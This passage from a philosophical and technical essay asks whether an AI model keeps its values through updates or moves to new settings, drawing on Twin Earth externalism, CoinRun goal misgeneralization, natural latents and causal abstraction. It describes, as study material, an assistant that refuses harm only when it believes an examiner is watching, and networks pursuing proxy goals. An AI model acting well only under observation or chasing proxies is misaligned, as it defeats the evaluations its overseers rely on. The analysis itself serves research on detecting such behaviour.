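To see what went wrong when the assistant moved to a new office, we have to look at what the green ticks stand for. A system's narrow role stops at its own inputs and outputs, while its wide role also includes the things in the world it is connected to. Some ordinary properties depend on such connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the example of a mosquito bite. A surgeon could make an identical mark on the skin, but it wouldn't be a bite, because no mosquito made it.

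### Twin Earth and arthritis

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that it has a liquid with a different chemical composition, XYZ, in place of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two apart. Putnam held that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If someone from Earth had pointed at XYZ and said "That's water", they would have been wrong.

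Other philosophers extended Putnam's argument from words to thoughts. Suppose someone on Earth in 1750 believes that water quenches thirst, and an exact counterpart on Twin Earth expresses a belief in the same words. The belief on Earth is true only if H₂O quenches thirst, and the one on Twin Earth only if XYZ does. The two people therefore have different beliefs, although they are alike inside (if we ignore the water in their bodies).

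Tyler Burge argued that what a person believes also depends on how other people use words. Jane has an ailment in her thigh and thinks it is arthritis. Her belief is false, because arthritis affects only the joints. Another community might use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including some in the thigh. According to Burge, if Jane had lived there with the same body and history, she would have had a true belief about a different disease.

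Many philosophers reject these conclusions. Tim Crane replies that Jane has the same concept in both communities, because she is disposed to think and act in the same ways, and that in ours she uses the wrong word for it. Externalism is the view that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings. In a 2009 survey, 51.1 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, and 20 per cent favoured internalism, which denies this.

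### Where a network's role ends

*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) distinguishes "short-armed" roles, which stop roughly at the skin, from the "long-armed" roles that Gilbert Harman proposed. On Harman's view, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in seeing red objects. A short-armed role includes the signals from the eyes but not the objects that caused them.

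Block prefers short-armed roles for explaining behaviour. In his example, he and his counterpart on Twin Earth each notice that their trousers are on fire and they are standing in front of a swimming pool. Both jump in, although one pool contains water and the other XYZ. The state they share helps explain why they both jump.

In a language model, a state's narrow role starts with the tokens the model receives and ends with the probabilities of the tokens it could produce. The wide role of the assistant's honesty also includes the colleague, the team the colleague never ran and the employer who will read the reference. If evaluators send the same request about an invented colleague, the tokens and activations can all be the same, but the test examines only the narrow role because there is no colleague and no employer to mislead.

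Philosophers disagree about where to draw the boundary between inside and outside, even for people. Brie Gertler argues that no boundary correctly sorts the views we take to be clearly internalist or externalist. A similar problem arises when an AI assistant saves notes in a file and reads them later. Editing the file changes the system's inner workings if the file is part of the system, but changes only an input if the system is just the network. The simplest choice for comparing checkpoints is to draw the boundary at the network's tokens and treat the notes as inputs.

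### Why holism presses hardest on narrow roles

A description of a narrow role can't refer to cats or dogs themselves, so it has to distinguish thoughts about them by their connections to other states and to inputs and outputs. This makes it hard to decide how many connections to include. Block points out that if we define "cat" only by inferences that seem true by definition, leaving out beliefs such as that cats probably purr, "cat" has the same role as "dog". If we include everything people believe about cats, the result is holism. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues more generally that functionalism about narrow content either is destructively holistic or can't establish when two individuals have thoughts with the same content.

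Block also describes an argument that ordinary learning changes narrow content. Twins grow up in two communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whisky. At ten, the difference has not yet affected them and they are internally alike, so the word has the same narrow content for both. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whisky. If the word's narrow content now differs between them, it has changed for at least one twin, although each learned only an everyday fact. The philosopher Michael Devitt disputes the argument. If the argument works, it would also apply to two copies of one checkpoint that learned different facts about green ticks.

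A wide role can stay fixed through this kind of learning. For the twin in the beer-drinking community, "grug" referred to beer at both ages, and only the twin's beliefs about it changed. Similarly, the assistant's honesty is about whether readers come to believe something false. Learning that "no complaints on record" misleads people changes the assistant's inner connections and replies, but not what its honesty is about. In an example of Fodor's that Block discusses, Fodor and a blind version of himself would share the concept of water because both are connected to it. Adding a camera to the assistant would likewise change its narrow role without necessarily changing what its honesty is about.

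But a connection to the right things is not enough to identify a value, because an assistant that wanted to deceive employers would be connected to the same colleague, team and readers as an honest one. To distinguish the two, we need to know what their inner states do with the information.

### Two factors and what ties them together

Two-factor theories therefore combine an inner factor, a state's role inside the system, with an outer factor, its connection to the world. Block holds that the inner factor matters most when we explain what people do, and the outer factor when we translate what they say. For values, the inner factor distinguishes the honest assistant from the deceiver, and the outer factor specifies what both are concerned with. We can also describe a change more exactly by saying which factor it affects. Learning that a phrase misleads people changes the inner factor, while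 moving to another office changes the outer one.

Fodor proposed treating narrow content as a function that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives the wide content a thought has there. For the assistant's habit of repeating only ticked claims, the function f would be:

f(first office) = repeat only claims that a colleague has checked

f(second office) = repeat only claims in saved files

The weights determine f, and the office determines which result applies. A narrow criterion compares the functions, while a wide one compares the results.

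A two-factor theory also has to explain what ties its factors together. Otherwise a state could have the inner role of honesty and yet be about the weather. Block answers that the inner role determines what kind of connection matters, but not what the state is connected to. He uses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose that Moses did none of the things described in the Bible and was really a travelling fig merchant who spread stories about himself. We would say that Moses hadn't done those things, not that he had never existed. Block concludes that we use the name for whoever has the right causal connection to it, and that this is a fact about how we think.

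We could test the assistant in a similar way by telling it that ticks in the new office show only that someone has saved the file. If it stops relying on them, it was using ticks as evidence of truth, and the move made that evidence less reliable. If it keeps repeating ticked claims, it may value the ticks themselves. Its inner dispositions help determine what its value is about, but not what a tick means in a particular office.

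A wide criterion also needs a rule for when a new connection replaces an old one. In one of Block's examples, a traveller from Earth lands in a body of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water." If the word's role depended only on what the traveller was touching at that moment, the message would be true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, and appeals to the "normal context" in which the traveller uses the word. On the day of the move, the assistant's normal context is still the old office. If it stays in the new office for ten years, that office presumably becomes normal at some point, but any particular date looks arbitrary.

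### What each criterion misses

Suppose that 98 per cent of ticked claims are true in the first office and 60 per cent in the second, and that the assistant repeats all of them. It now passes on 40 falsehoods per hundred claims instead of two. A narrow criterion detects no change, which is a serious omission for anyone who relies on the assistant's work.

Under a wide criterion that lets the new office determine what the value is about, the network has a new value, although no weight has changed. Block shows why such results are odd by imagining a bus with travellers from Earth and Twin Earth. The travellers from Earth prefer drinking water to drinking petrol, but those from Twin Earth have no such preference, because they have never encountered water or had a word for it. Nothing in the travellers' genes or in what has reached their senses accounts for this difference, so Block objects that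 psychologists would have to attribute it to a factor that makes no physical difference to anyone's body.

Developers would face the same difficulty with a model that runs in thousands of offices. On the wide criterion, copies with identical weights could have different values, and someone could give a copy a new value by changing what an icon means. Nobody could find the cause by inspecting the network. Reporting that the network is the same and its surroundings have changed would be more useful, because the owner could then correct the ticks instead of retraining the assistant.

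### The coin and the right-hand edge

Training can also fail to settle which of several things a network's goal is about. An early example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward and is always at the end, so a network that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand edge can do equally well.

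In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on such levels and then moved the coin. The networks still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a network keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

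The networks might have been seeking the wall at the end of the level rather than moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The player reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the player was just in front of the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The same training had therefore given two parts of one system different apparent goals, neither of which was the coin.

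Later experiments support this interpretation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network with the standard training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline. The trained network did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it. Its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

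During training, the networks' success was connected equally to the coin and to the edge, so a wide role based on those connections doesn't determine which one they sought. Their narrow roles were more definite, because a narrow role includes what a network would do if the coin were somewhere else. The tests with moved coins and permeable walls revealed part of these narrow roles. The tests can't rule out every other goal, but they show that much of the ambiguity was in the training levels rather than in the trained networks.

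### Functions fixed by history

Some philosophers give more weight to a state's history than to its present effects. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. Ruth Millikan built a theory of mental content on functions of this kind, and Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea developed related theories. In these theories, what a state is about depends on what selection or learning shaped it to do.

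Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* describes how training can create representations where there were none. NETtalk, a network from 1987, learned to convert English text into a code for its pronunciation. Before training, its hidden activations were correlated with many features of the text, but Shea argues that correlation alone isn't representation. During training, the hidden layer came to separate vowels from consonants. On a historical theory, its activations can then count as representing vowels because separating vowels from consonants had helped the network pronounce words correctly.

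Such a theory plausibly describes the moved network. If training taught the assistant to rely on ticks because they went with checked claims, its reliance on ticks still has the function of keeping out unchecked claims. After the move, the assistant has the same value, but that value no longer works as it should in the new surroundings.

The theory is less helpful when the network itself has changed. In the slow slide, a historical theory implies that the state behind the assistant's honesty still has the function of preventing falsehoods but now performs it badly. This explains why we regard the change as a failure. But if the state stopped affecting choices, it would no longer be a value in the sense used here, whatever its original function. The later updates are also part of the state's history, so if they rewarded flattery, they may have given it a new function. We would then need to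 decide how much recent training is enough to outweigh the old.

History can also be ambiguous. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Millikan held that the signal in the frog's brain represents food, because catching food helped the frog's ancestors survive. Neander held that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the function of the frog's visual system is to detect such things. In CoinRun, moving right earned a reward because the coin was there, so we could say that training gave the networks the function of getting coins or of moving right. Only the second description predicts what they did when the coin was moved.

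A strict historical theory also denies values to some networks that behave well. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed him and, by coincidence, an exact replica of him appeared in a swamp. He held that the replica would have no thoughts, because it lacked the right history. If someone generated random weights that happened to match the assistant's exactly, the strict theory would imply that the resulting network had no values, although it would write the same honest references. The difference in history would be irrelevant to anyone deciding whether to use the network.

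### When two models share a variable

To ask whether two checkpoints value the same thing, we first need to know whether they represent the same thing. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions, two models with different inner workings are guaranteed to share a latent variable. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, the temperature of a gas is a latent variable for a model that observes only the states of separate parts of the gas.

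Suppose a checkpoint has two sources of information about the colleague, old e-mails (X₁) and payroll records (X₂). Let Λ be whether the colleague ran a team. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, the e-mails tell us nothing more about the payroll records, and the records tell us nothing more about the e-mails. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
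- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from the e-mails alone, and also from the payroll records alone.

Suppose that a later checkpoint makes the same predictions about the e-mails and the records using a different latent variable. If that variable also satisfies mediation, then by the theorem it determines Λ. The later variable has to contain whatever the two sources have in common, since otherwise we could still learn something about one source from the other after learning the variable. This includes Λ, because we can learn Λ from either source. For example, the later variable might include both whether the colleague ran a team and whether the colleague wrote e-mails in the morning. We could then recover Λ by ignoring the part about mornings.

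Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The later checkpoint could use either the complete e-mails or the complete payroll records as its latent variable, since either satisfies mediation. The guarantee therefore requires that we can work out Λ from either source alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both checkpoints use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

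The conditions need to hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Either batch almost determines which side came up more often in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has one bit). The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines which side comes up more often to within about 0.12 bits.

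This is a promising way to show that two checkpoints represent the same thing, but it doesn't show that any particular network's checkpoints do. Natural latents don't always exist, and naming a variable "honesty" or "harm" doesn't make it one. The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two observables, and an update may change those predictions. Even when the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, researchers still have to find the activations that carry the variable.

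A variable can also meet the conditions in training but not afterwards. In the original CoinRun levels, the positions of the coin and the right-hand edge could each be inferred from the other, so a single variable for both would be a natural latent. Once the coin is moved, neither position can be inferred from the other and the variable no longer qualifies. The conditions depend on what the models predict, not on what causes their observations. A person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth who made the same predictions could therefore share a latent variable for "water", although the first was in contact with H₂O and the second with XYZ.

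Two networks can share a variable without having the same values. An honest assistant and a deceiver could both represent whether the colleague ran a team, and the deceiver could use that variable to choose the false sentence.

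## Causal abstraction as a coarse-grained role

When two networks share a variable, we can compare their values only by comparing how each uses it. One way to do this is to write a simple model of how a few variables lead to a choice, change one of those variables inside the network, and check whether the network's choice changes as the model predicts. If the model correctly predicts the effects of such changes, it is a causal abstraction of the network. It then describes a coarse-grained role, which leaves out most of the network's detail but is exact enough to test.

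### Causal models and interventions

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this relation to explain what it takes for a brain or a neural network to carry out a particular computation. They treat both the system and the computation as causal models. A causal model has variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a rule that determines the variable's value from the values of others. In a neural network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms.

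An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. In a model of a heating system, for example, a thermostat normally determines whether the boiler is on. An intervention could hold the boiler at "on" whatever the temperature, and the model would then predict how warm the house gets.

Let N be a network and S a simple model. To compare them, we need a function τ that turns states of N into states of S, and a function ω that turns interventions on N into interventions on S. S is an abstraction of N if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

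τ(N after i) = S after ω(i)

We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the simple model. The outcome has to be the same either way.

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the simple model corresponds to a group of variables in the network, and the groups don't overlap. Some of the network's variables may belong to no group, and the simple model leaves them out.

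### A circuit that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. Two circles and two squares get a "yes", and so do a circle with a square and a star with a moon. Two circles and a star with a moon get a "no".

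A simple circuit with seven variables can do this. The inputs A₁ to A₄ are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The units of the first hidden layer are:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

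Let p stand for h₁ + h₂, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and let q stand for h₃ + h₄, which does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q))

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
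| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The translation map matches activations to values of the circuit's variables. B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

The table shows that the network gives the right answers, but it could do so without working like the circuit, so we test this by intervening on both. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so C is 0. If we set B₁ to 0 in the circuit, B₁ and B₂ are equal and C becomes 1. To do the same in the network, we run it on another input whose first pair doesn't match, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), and copy the resulting values of h₁ and h₂ into the original run. Then p is 1, y is max(0, 0 − 1.98) = 0, and C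 is 1, as in the circuit. The other interventions of this kind also give the same result in both, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

The example also shows that a coarse-grained role can survive one update but not another of the same size, even though both alter the full causal profile of the first hidden layer. If an update changes 0.99 to 0.97, the output for unlike pairs rises from 0.01 to 0.03, and the circuit still fits perfectly. If it changes 0.99 to 1.01, the output is 0, meaning "yes", in every row, so the circuit no longer fits.

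### Variables spread over several units

Trained networks are seldom this tidy. In the small network where honesty and kindness share two hidden units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, so neither unit corresponds to a, the signal that a sentence is false. But we can describe the same activations in other terms:

a = (h₁ + h₂) / 2, b = (h₁ − h₂) / 2

This loses no information, because we can recover h₁ and h₂ from a and b. To change a alone, we convert the activations to a and b, change a, and convert back to h₁ and h₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow such a reversible step before the grouping, and call the result abstraction under translation. The translation map then includes both the reversible step and the grouping.

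Researchers report that, in networks trained on the matching-pairs task, they could not find the circuit by grouping hidden units directly but found it after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

### A criterion for keeping a value

Causal abstraction suggests a criterion for whether a network has kept a value. A value persists through an update if the same simple model, with the value as one of its variables, still predicts the effects of interventions on the new checkpoint within a set margin of error.

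Researchers measure the error with interchange interventions, like the one that copied h₁ and h₂. They run the network on a source input, copy some of its activations into a run on a base input, and make the corresponding change in the simple model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) defines interchange-intervention accuracy as the share of these interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output.

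This measure can detect changes that don't affect a network's answers. In one of their examples, a tiny network should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its hidden units are 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. It is right for all four inputs. The simple model has one variable for each input, but each hidden unit also responds slightly to the other input. If the base is (1, 1) and we copy the first unit from a run on (1, 0), the sum falls from 1.05 to 1, and the network answers "false". The simple model predicts "true", because the first input is 1 in both runs. The network's accuracy on this measure is 26 out of 32, or 81.25 per cent. One training update aimed at this fault raised it to 100 per cent without changing the answer to any input.

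Suppose our assistant can also delete files and send messages, and values not harming people. In the simple model, H is 1 if carrying out a request would harm someone, and the assistant refuses if and only if H is 1. H changes from request to request, but the assistant's value is the lasting arrangement in which the prospect of harm sets H to 1 and H being 1 leads to a refusal.

We choose 1,000 pairs of requests, with equal numbers of the four combinations of harmful and harmless. In one pair, the base request is to delete the user's own old drafts, and the source request is to delete a colleague's only copy of a report. When we copy the activations for H from source to base, the simple model predicts that the assistant will refuse to delete the drafts. The invented results are:

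| Checkpoint | Translation map | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | original | 96% |
| After learning postal codes | original | 95% |
| After new wiring | original | 51% |
| After new wiring | newly fitted | 95% |
| After training to obey every request | original | 50% |
| After training to obey every request | newly fitted | 50% |

A useless map would also score 50 per cent. If we copied activations unrelated to harm, the assistant would treat the base request as usual, which is what the simple model predicts whenever both requests are harmful or both are harmless. With a permitted error of 10 per cent, the value counts as surviving the postal codes but not the training in obedience.

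*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of approximate abstraction, but we must choose which interventions to sample, how to score the results and where to put the cutoff. These choices matter in the slow slide. Suppose the assistant always carries out requests when H is 0, but its rate of refusal when H is 1 falls from 98 to 48 per cent. Overall accuracy falls only from 99 to 74 per cent, because the harmless sources still give perfect results. It would still be 90 per cent if the assistant refused only 80 per cent of harmful requests. We should therefore set a separate cutoff for the interventions that ought to produce a refusal.

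Allowing some error also lets us describe certain failures as mistakes. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the circuit except that it treats one unlike pair as alike. A more complicated model could fit this network perfectly by including the exception, but the simpler model lets us say that the network misrepresents that pair. Likewise, if the assistant overlooks the harm in one unusual request, we would normally say that it made a mistake, not that its value contains an exception for such requests.

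### The old translation map or a new one

After the new wiring, the original map gives 51 per cent and a newly fitted one gives 95 per cent. The original map tests whether the same activations still carry the value, while fitting a new map tests whether any activations now play the same role. A criterion based on roles has to allow the new map, because otherwise it would count every change of realizer as a change of value.

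The new mechanism could also have brought a new motive. To check, we add a variable E to the simple model for whether the assistant thinks an examiner is watching. The model predicts that changing E has no effect on refusals. If the assistant now refuses only to get good marks, copying E from an unobserved conversation into an observed one should make it stop refusing. The criterion can distinguish a new mechanism that keeps the old motive from one that brings a new motive, as long as the simple model includes the variable on which they differ.

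Networks sometimes keep an algorithm while its parts change, as Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 with the task about Mary, John and the drink. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, one attention head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task.

The researchers first worked out the algorithm at the end of training. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, and others use this to direct attention away from that name. A last group either copies the remaining name or makes the repeated one less likely. At each earlier checkpoint, the researchers looked for heads that did these jobs. They disabled the heads for one step at a time and measured the effect as a share of the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed to that step. Once the algorithm had formed, these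 shares stayed fairly stable in models with between 160 million and 2.8 billion weights. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that copy or suppress names.

In effect, Tigges and colleagues kept one simple model and fitted a new translation map at each checkpoint, but they considered only whole attention heads that passed a test for a particular job. Shares of 50 or 70 per cent also mean that other mechanisms may be involved. They warn that harder tasks can be solved by more algorithms and might not show the same stability. Other researchers later studied the task with the names again and found that a sufficiently flexible map can make a model that has learned nothing appear to implement an algorithm.

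### When every network fits every algorithm

A second network from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how a map can make an unused variable look like a cause. The network has two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. Suppose we let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 whenever D₁ = D₂. Under this map, the network implements the matching-pairs circuit. But to change B₁ while keeping B₂ the same, we have to change D₂ as well, and only the change in D₂ alters the output.

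Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible in almost any network. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some possible activations would lead to each possible answer.
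4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answers on the task.

If these hold, then for any algorithm that gives the same answers, there is a translation map under which the network implements it perfectly.

The proof treats the map as a very large lookup table. Because every input produces a different pattern of activations, the map can assign each pattern a code in which each number alone identifies the input. We can then read the value of any variable in the algorithm from one number. An intervention combines numbers from different inputs into a code that no ordinary run produces. The map can assign this code to any unused activations, so we choose some that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. By assumption 3 such activations exist, and there are always enough of them.

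Hilary Putnam gave a related argument in 1988 against the idea that a system carries out a computation if we can pair its states with the computation's states. Such pairings are too easy to find, as with the bucket of water and the machine that counts. Many philosophers thought the solution was to require the system's states to have the right causes and effects, including those they would have in other conditions. Chalmers also required each part of the computation's state to have a counterpart in the system. Causal abstraction includes requirements like these, so Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

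If we allow any map, the criterion for keeping a value fails in the opposite way to holism. It then compares only answers, so no update counts as replacing a value as long as the answers stay the same. An assistant that had come to avoid harm only to get good marks would pass if it still gave the right answers to the requests we tested.

The theorem does not cover updates that change the answers, because of assumption 5. But Sutter and colleagues found experimentally that the problem extends beyond the theorem. They tried to map a simple algorithm for the names task onto Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million weights. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names occur. Their most flexible map, an eight-layer neural network, reached 100 per cent accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The 410-million-weight model didn't begin to learn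 the task until about step 3,000 of training, but the eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. Since a model with random weights can't do the task, the map must have supplied what the model lacked.

They found a similar pattern in small networks for the matching-pairs task, where a flexible map scored over 80 per cent before any training. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can find it.

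### Limits on the translation map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which rotate activation space but don't bend it. This would exclude the map that defines B₂ by whether D₁ equals D₂. It also fits much of the evidence. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that the model uses but represents non-linearly. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed how well the model did the task.

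But networks don't necessarily store values linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have developed non-linear codes. If an update moved the assistant's harm variable into such a code, anyone using a linear criterion would conclude that the value was gone, even though the assistant still refused for the same reason. Sutter and colleagues find the linear view appealing but admit that they can't justify it formally.

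Another remedy is to allow complex maps but penalize complexity. Their results give this some support, because simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. But the penalty is hard to choose. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, an untrained model with a perfect score on an eight-layer map fails when each layer subtracts five percentage points, which leaves 60, but passes when each layer subtracts one, which leaves 92. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, and never settled it. A developer could avoid the choice by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well on the untrained copy, its success is no evidence that the trained network has the value.

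Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any translation, but they deny that this always explains its behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases and after further learning. Suppose a child solves the matching-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she is using the circuit, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to solve a version with arrows. If she can't, the circuit was the wrong description of her ability.

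A lookup table has no entries for new cases, so testing a map on them should expose maps that perform the computation attributed to the network. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. But their maps succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, even in the untrained models. An ordinary held-out test is therefore too easy, and the new cases have to differ in kind from those used to fit the map.

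For the assistant, we could fit the map on requests to delete files and test it on requests for medical advice. We could also test a prediction about learning. If we teach the assistant that a certain cleaning product is poisonous, without showing it any refusals, it should start refusing to recommend the product as a food additive, and H should cause the refusal. This remedy suits values especially well, because a value by definition steers choices across many situations. We still need to limit the map, since a badly fitted map can also fail on new cases. But we can now choose between limits by which kind of map predicts best.

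### Several explanations of one network

Even strict limits may leave more than one simple model that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to report whether exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking for the first without the second and then for the second without the first. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms on every possible group of neurons. Both fitted with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, each in several places in the network.

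This result needs only simple maps, in which each variable corresponds to a group of neurons. It depends partly on the small size of the task, because with only four possible inputs, few interventions could tell the algorithms apart. A language model has far more inputs, but also far more places where an algorithm might fit.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. If we only want to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be enough. That is less reassuring when we want to know whether a value has persisted. Suppose two simple models fit the original assistant equally well. In one, it refuses requests that would harm someone, and in the other, it refuses requests that break company rules. All the harmful requests we tested also broke the rules. If only the model about rules still fits after an update, whether the value counts as having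 persisted depends on which model we started with. Researchers handled the same problem in CoinRun by moving the coin away from the edge. Here, we need to test the assistant both before and after the update on harmful requests that the rules permit and harmless ones that they forbid.

### How specific a cause should be

We also need a reason to describe a value at one level of detail rather than another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992). A trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. The better explanation is that the target was red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. On Yablo's view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, and so no more specific than the effect requires.

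A full causal profile is too specific to be a good explanation, just as "crimson" is too specific to explain why a bird that pecks at any red target pecked at a crimson one. If the assistant refuses to delete a colleague's report, its exact activations and weights were enough to produce the refusal, but slightly different ones would have produced it too. The refusal depended on the assistant registering harm and on harm counting against the action. A cause can also be too general. "Coloured" would be a poor explanation of the peck, because the bird would have ignored a blue target. Similarly, "a state that makes some requests less likely to succeed" is too general to explain the refusal, because it also applies to an assistant that refuses whatever bores it.

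This gives us a principled reply to the argument that if some causes and effects belong to a value's role, all of them must. We can leave out details that make no difference to the effect we want to explain. How much we can leave out depends on the effect. If we want to explain why the probability of a refusal was exactly 97.31 per cent, almost every weight matters and we are back with the full causal profile, but far less matters if we only want to explain why the assistant refused at all. We can use proportionality to decide how specific a value should be only after we have decided for ourselves which choices the value is supposed to explain.

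## A value's role in choice, apart from belief

When the assistant stopped writing "no complaints on record", one of its beliefs had changed but its honesty had not. To distinguish a change in belief from a change in values, we can hold the assistant's beliefs fixed and ask what its values contribute to its choices. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, gives an exact answer for an ideal agent.

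### Utility and its scale

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and an ideal agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent can either take the middle outcome for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. It will gamble if the chance of getting the best outcome is above 0.5.

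If we know the probabilities, the agent's preferences between gambles determine its utility function u except for a positive scale a and a constant b:

u′ = a × u + b, with a > 0

If we multiply each utility by 3 and add 7, the numbers become 7, 22 and 37, but the agent still gambles only when the chance of the best outcome is above 0.5. The change is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 25 and 100, which keeps the outcomes in order, but the agent now gambles at any chance above 0.25.

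This suggests that a network keeps its values through an update if its utilities before and after differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. On this criterion, honesty can grow weaker only relative to something else the assistant values. If every utility halves, an ideal agent chooses as before, but an agent whose choices are partly random might not, because the differences between its options would be smaller relative to the noise.

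### Rewards that lead to the same choices

When an agent makes a series of choices, researchers often describe its goal by a reward function R, which gives a number for each step. The agent tries to get the highest total, usually with later rewards counting for less. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that we can change such a function in more ways without changing the best policy, which is the best rule for choosing an action in each state. We pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add this to the reward:

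F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state is subtracted when it leaves, so the additions cancel along any path except at its ends.

Suppose the assistant can write a report immediately, for a reward of 5, or check its claims and then write it, for a reward of 10. We set γ to 1 and assign a potential of 6 to the state in which the claims have been checked and 0 to every other state.

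| Path | Original rewards | Rewards with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Write at once | 5 | 5 |
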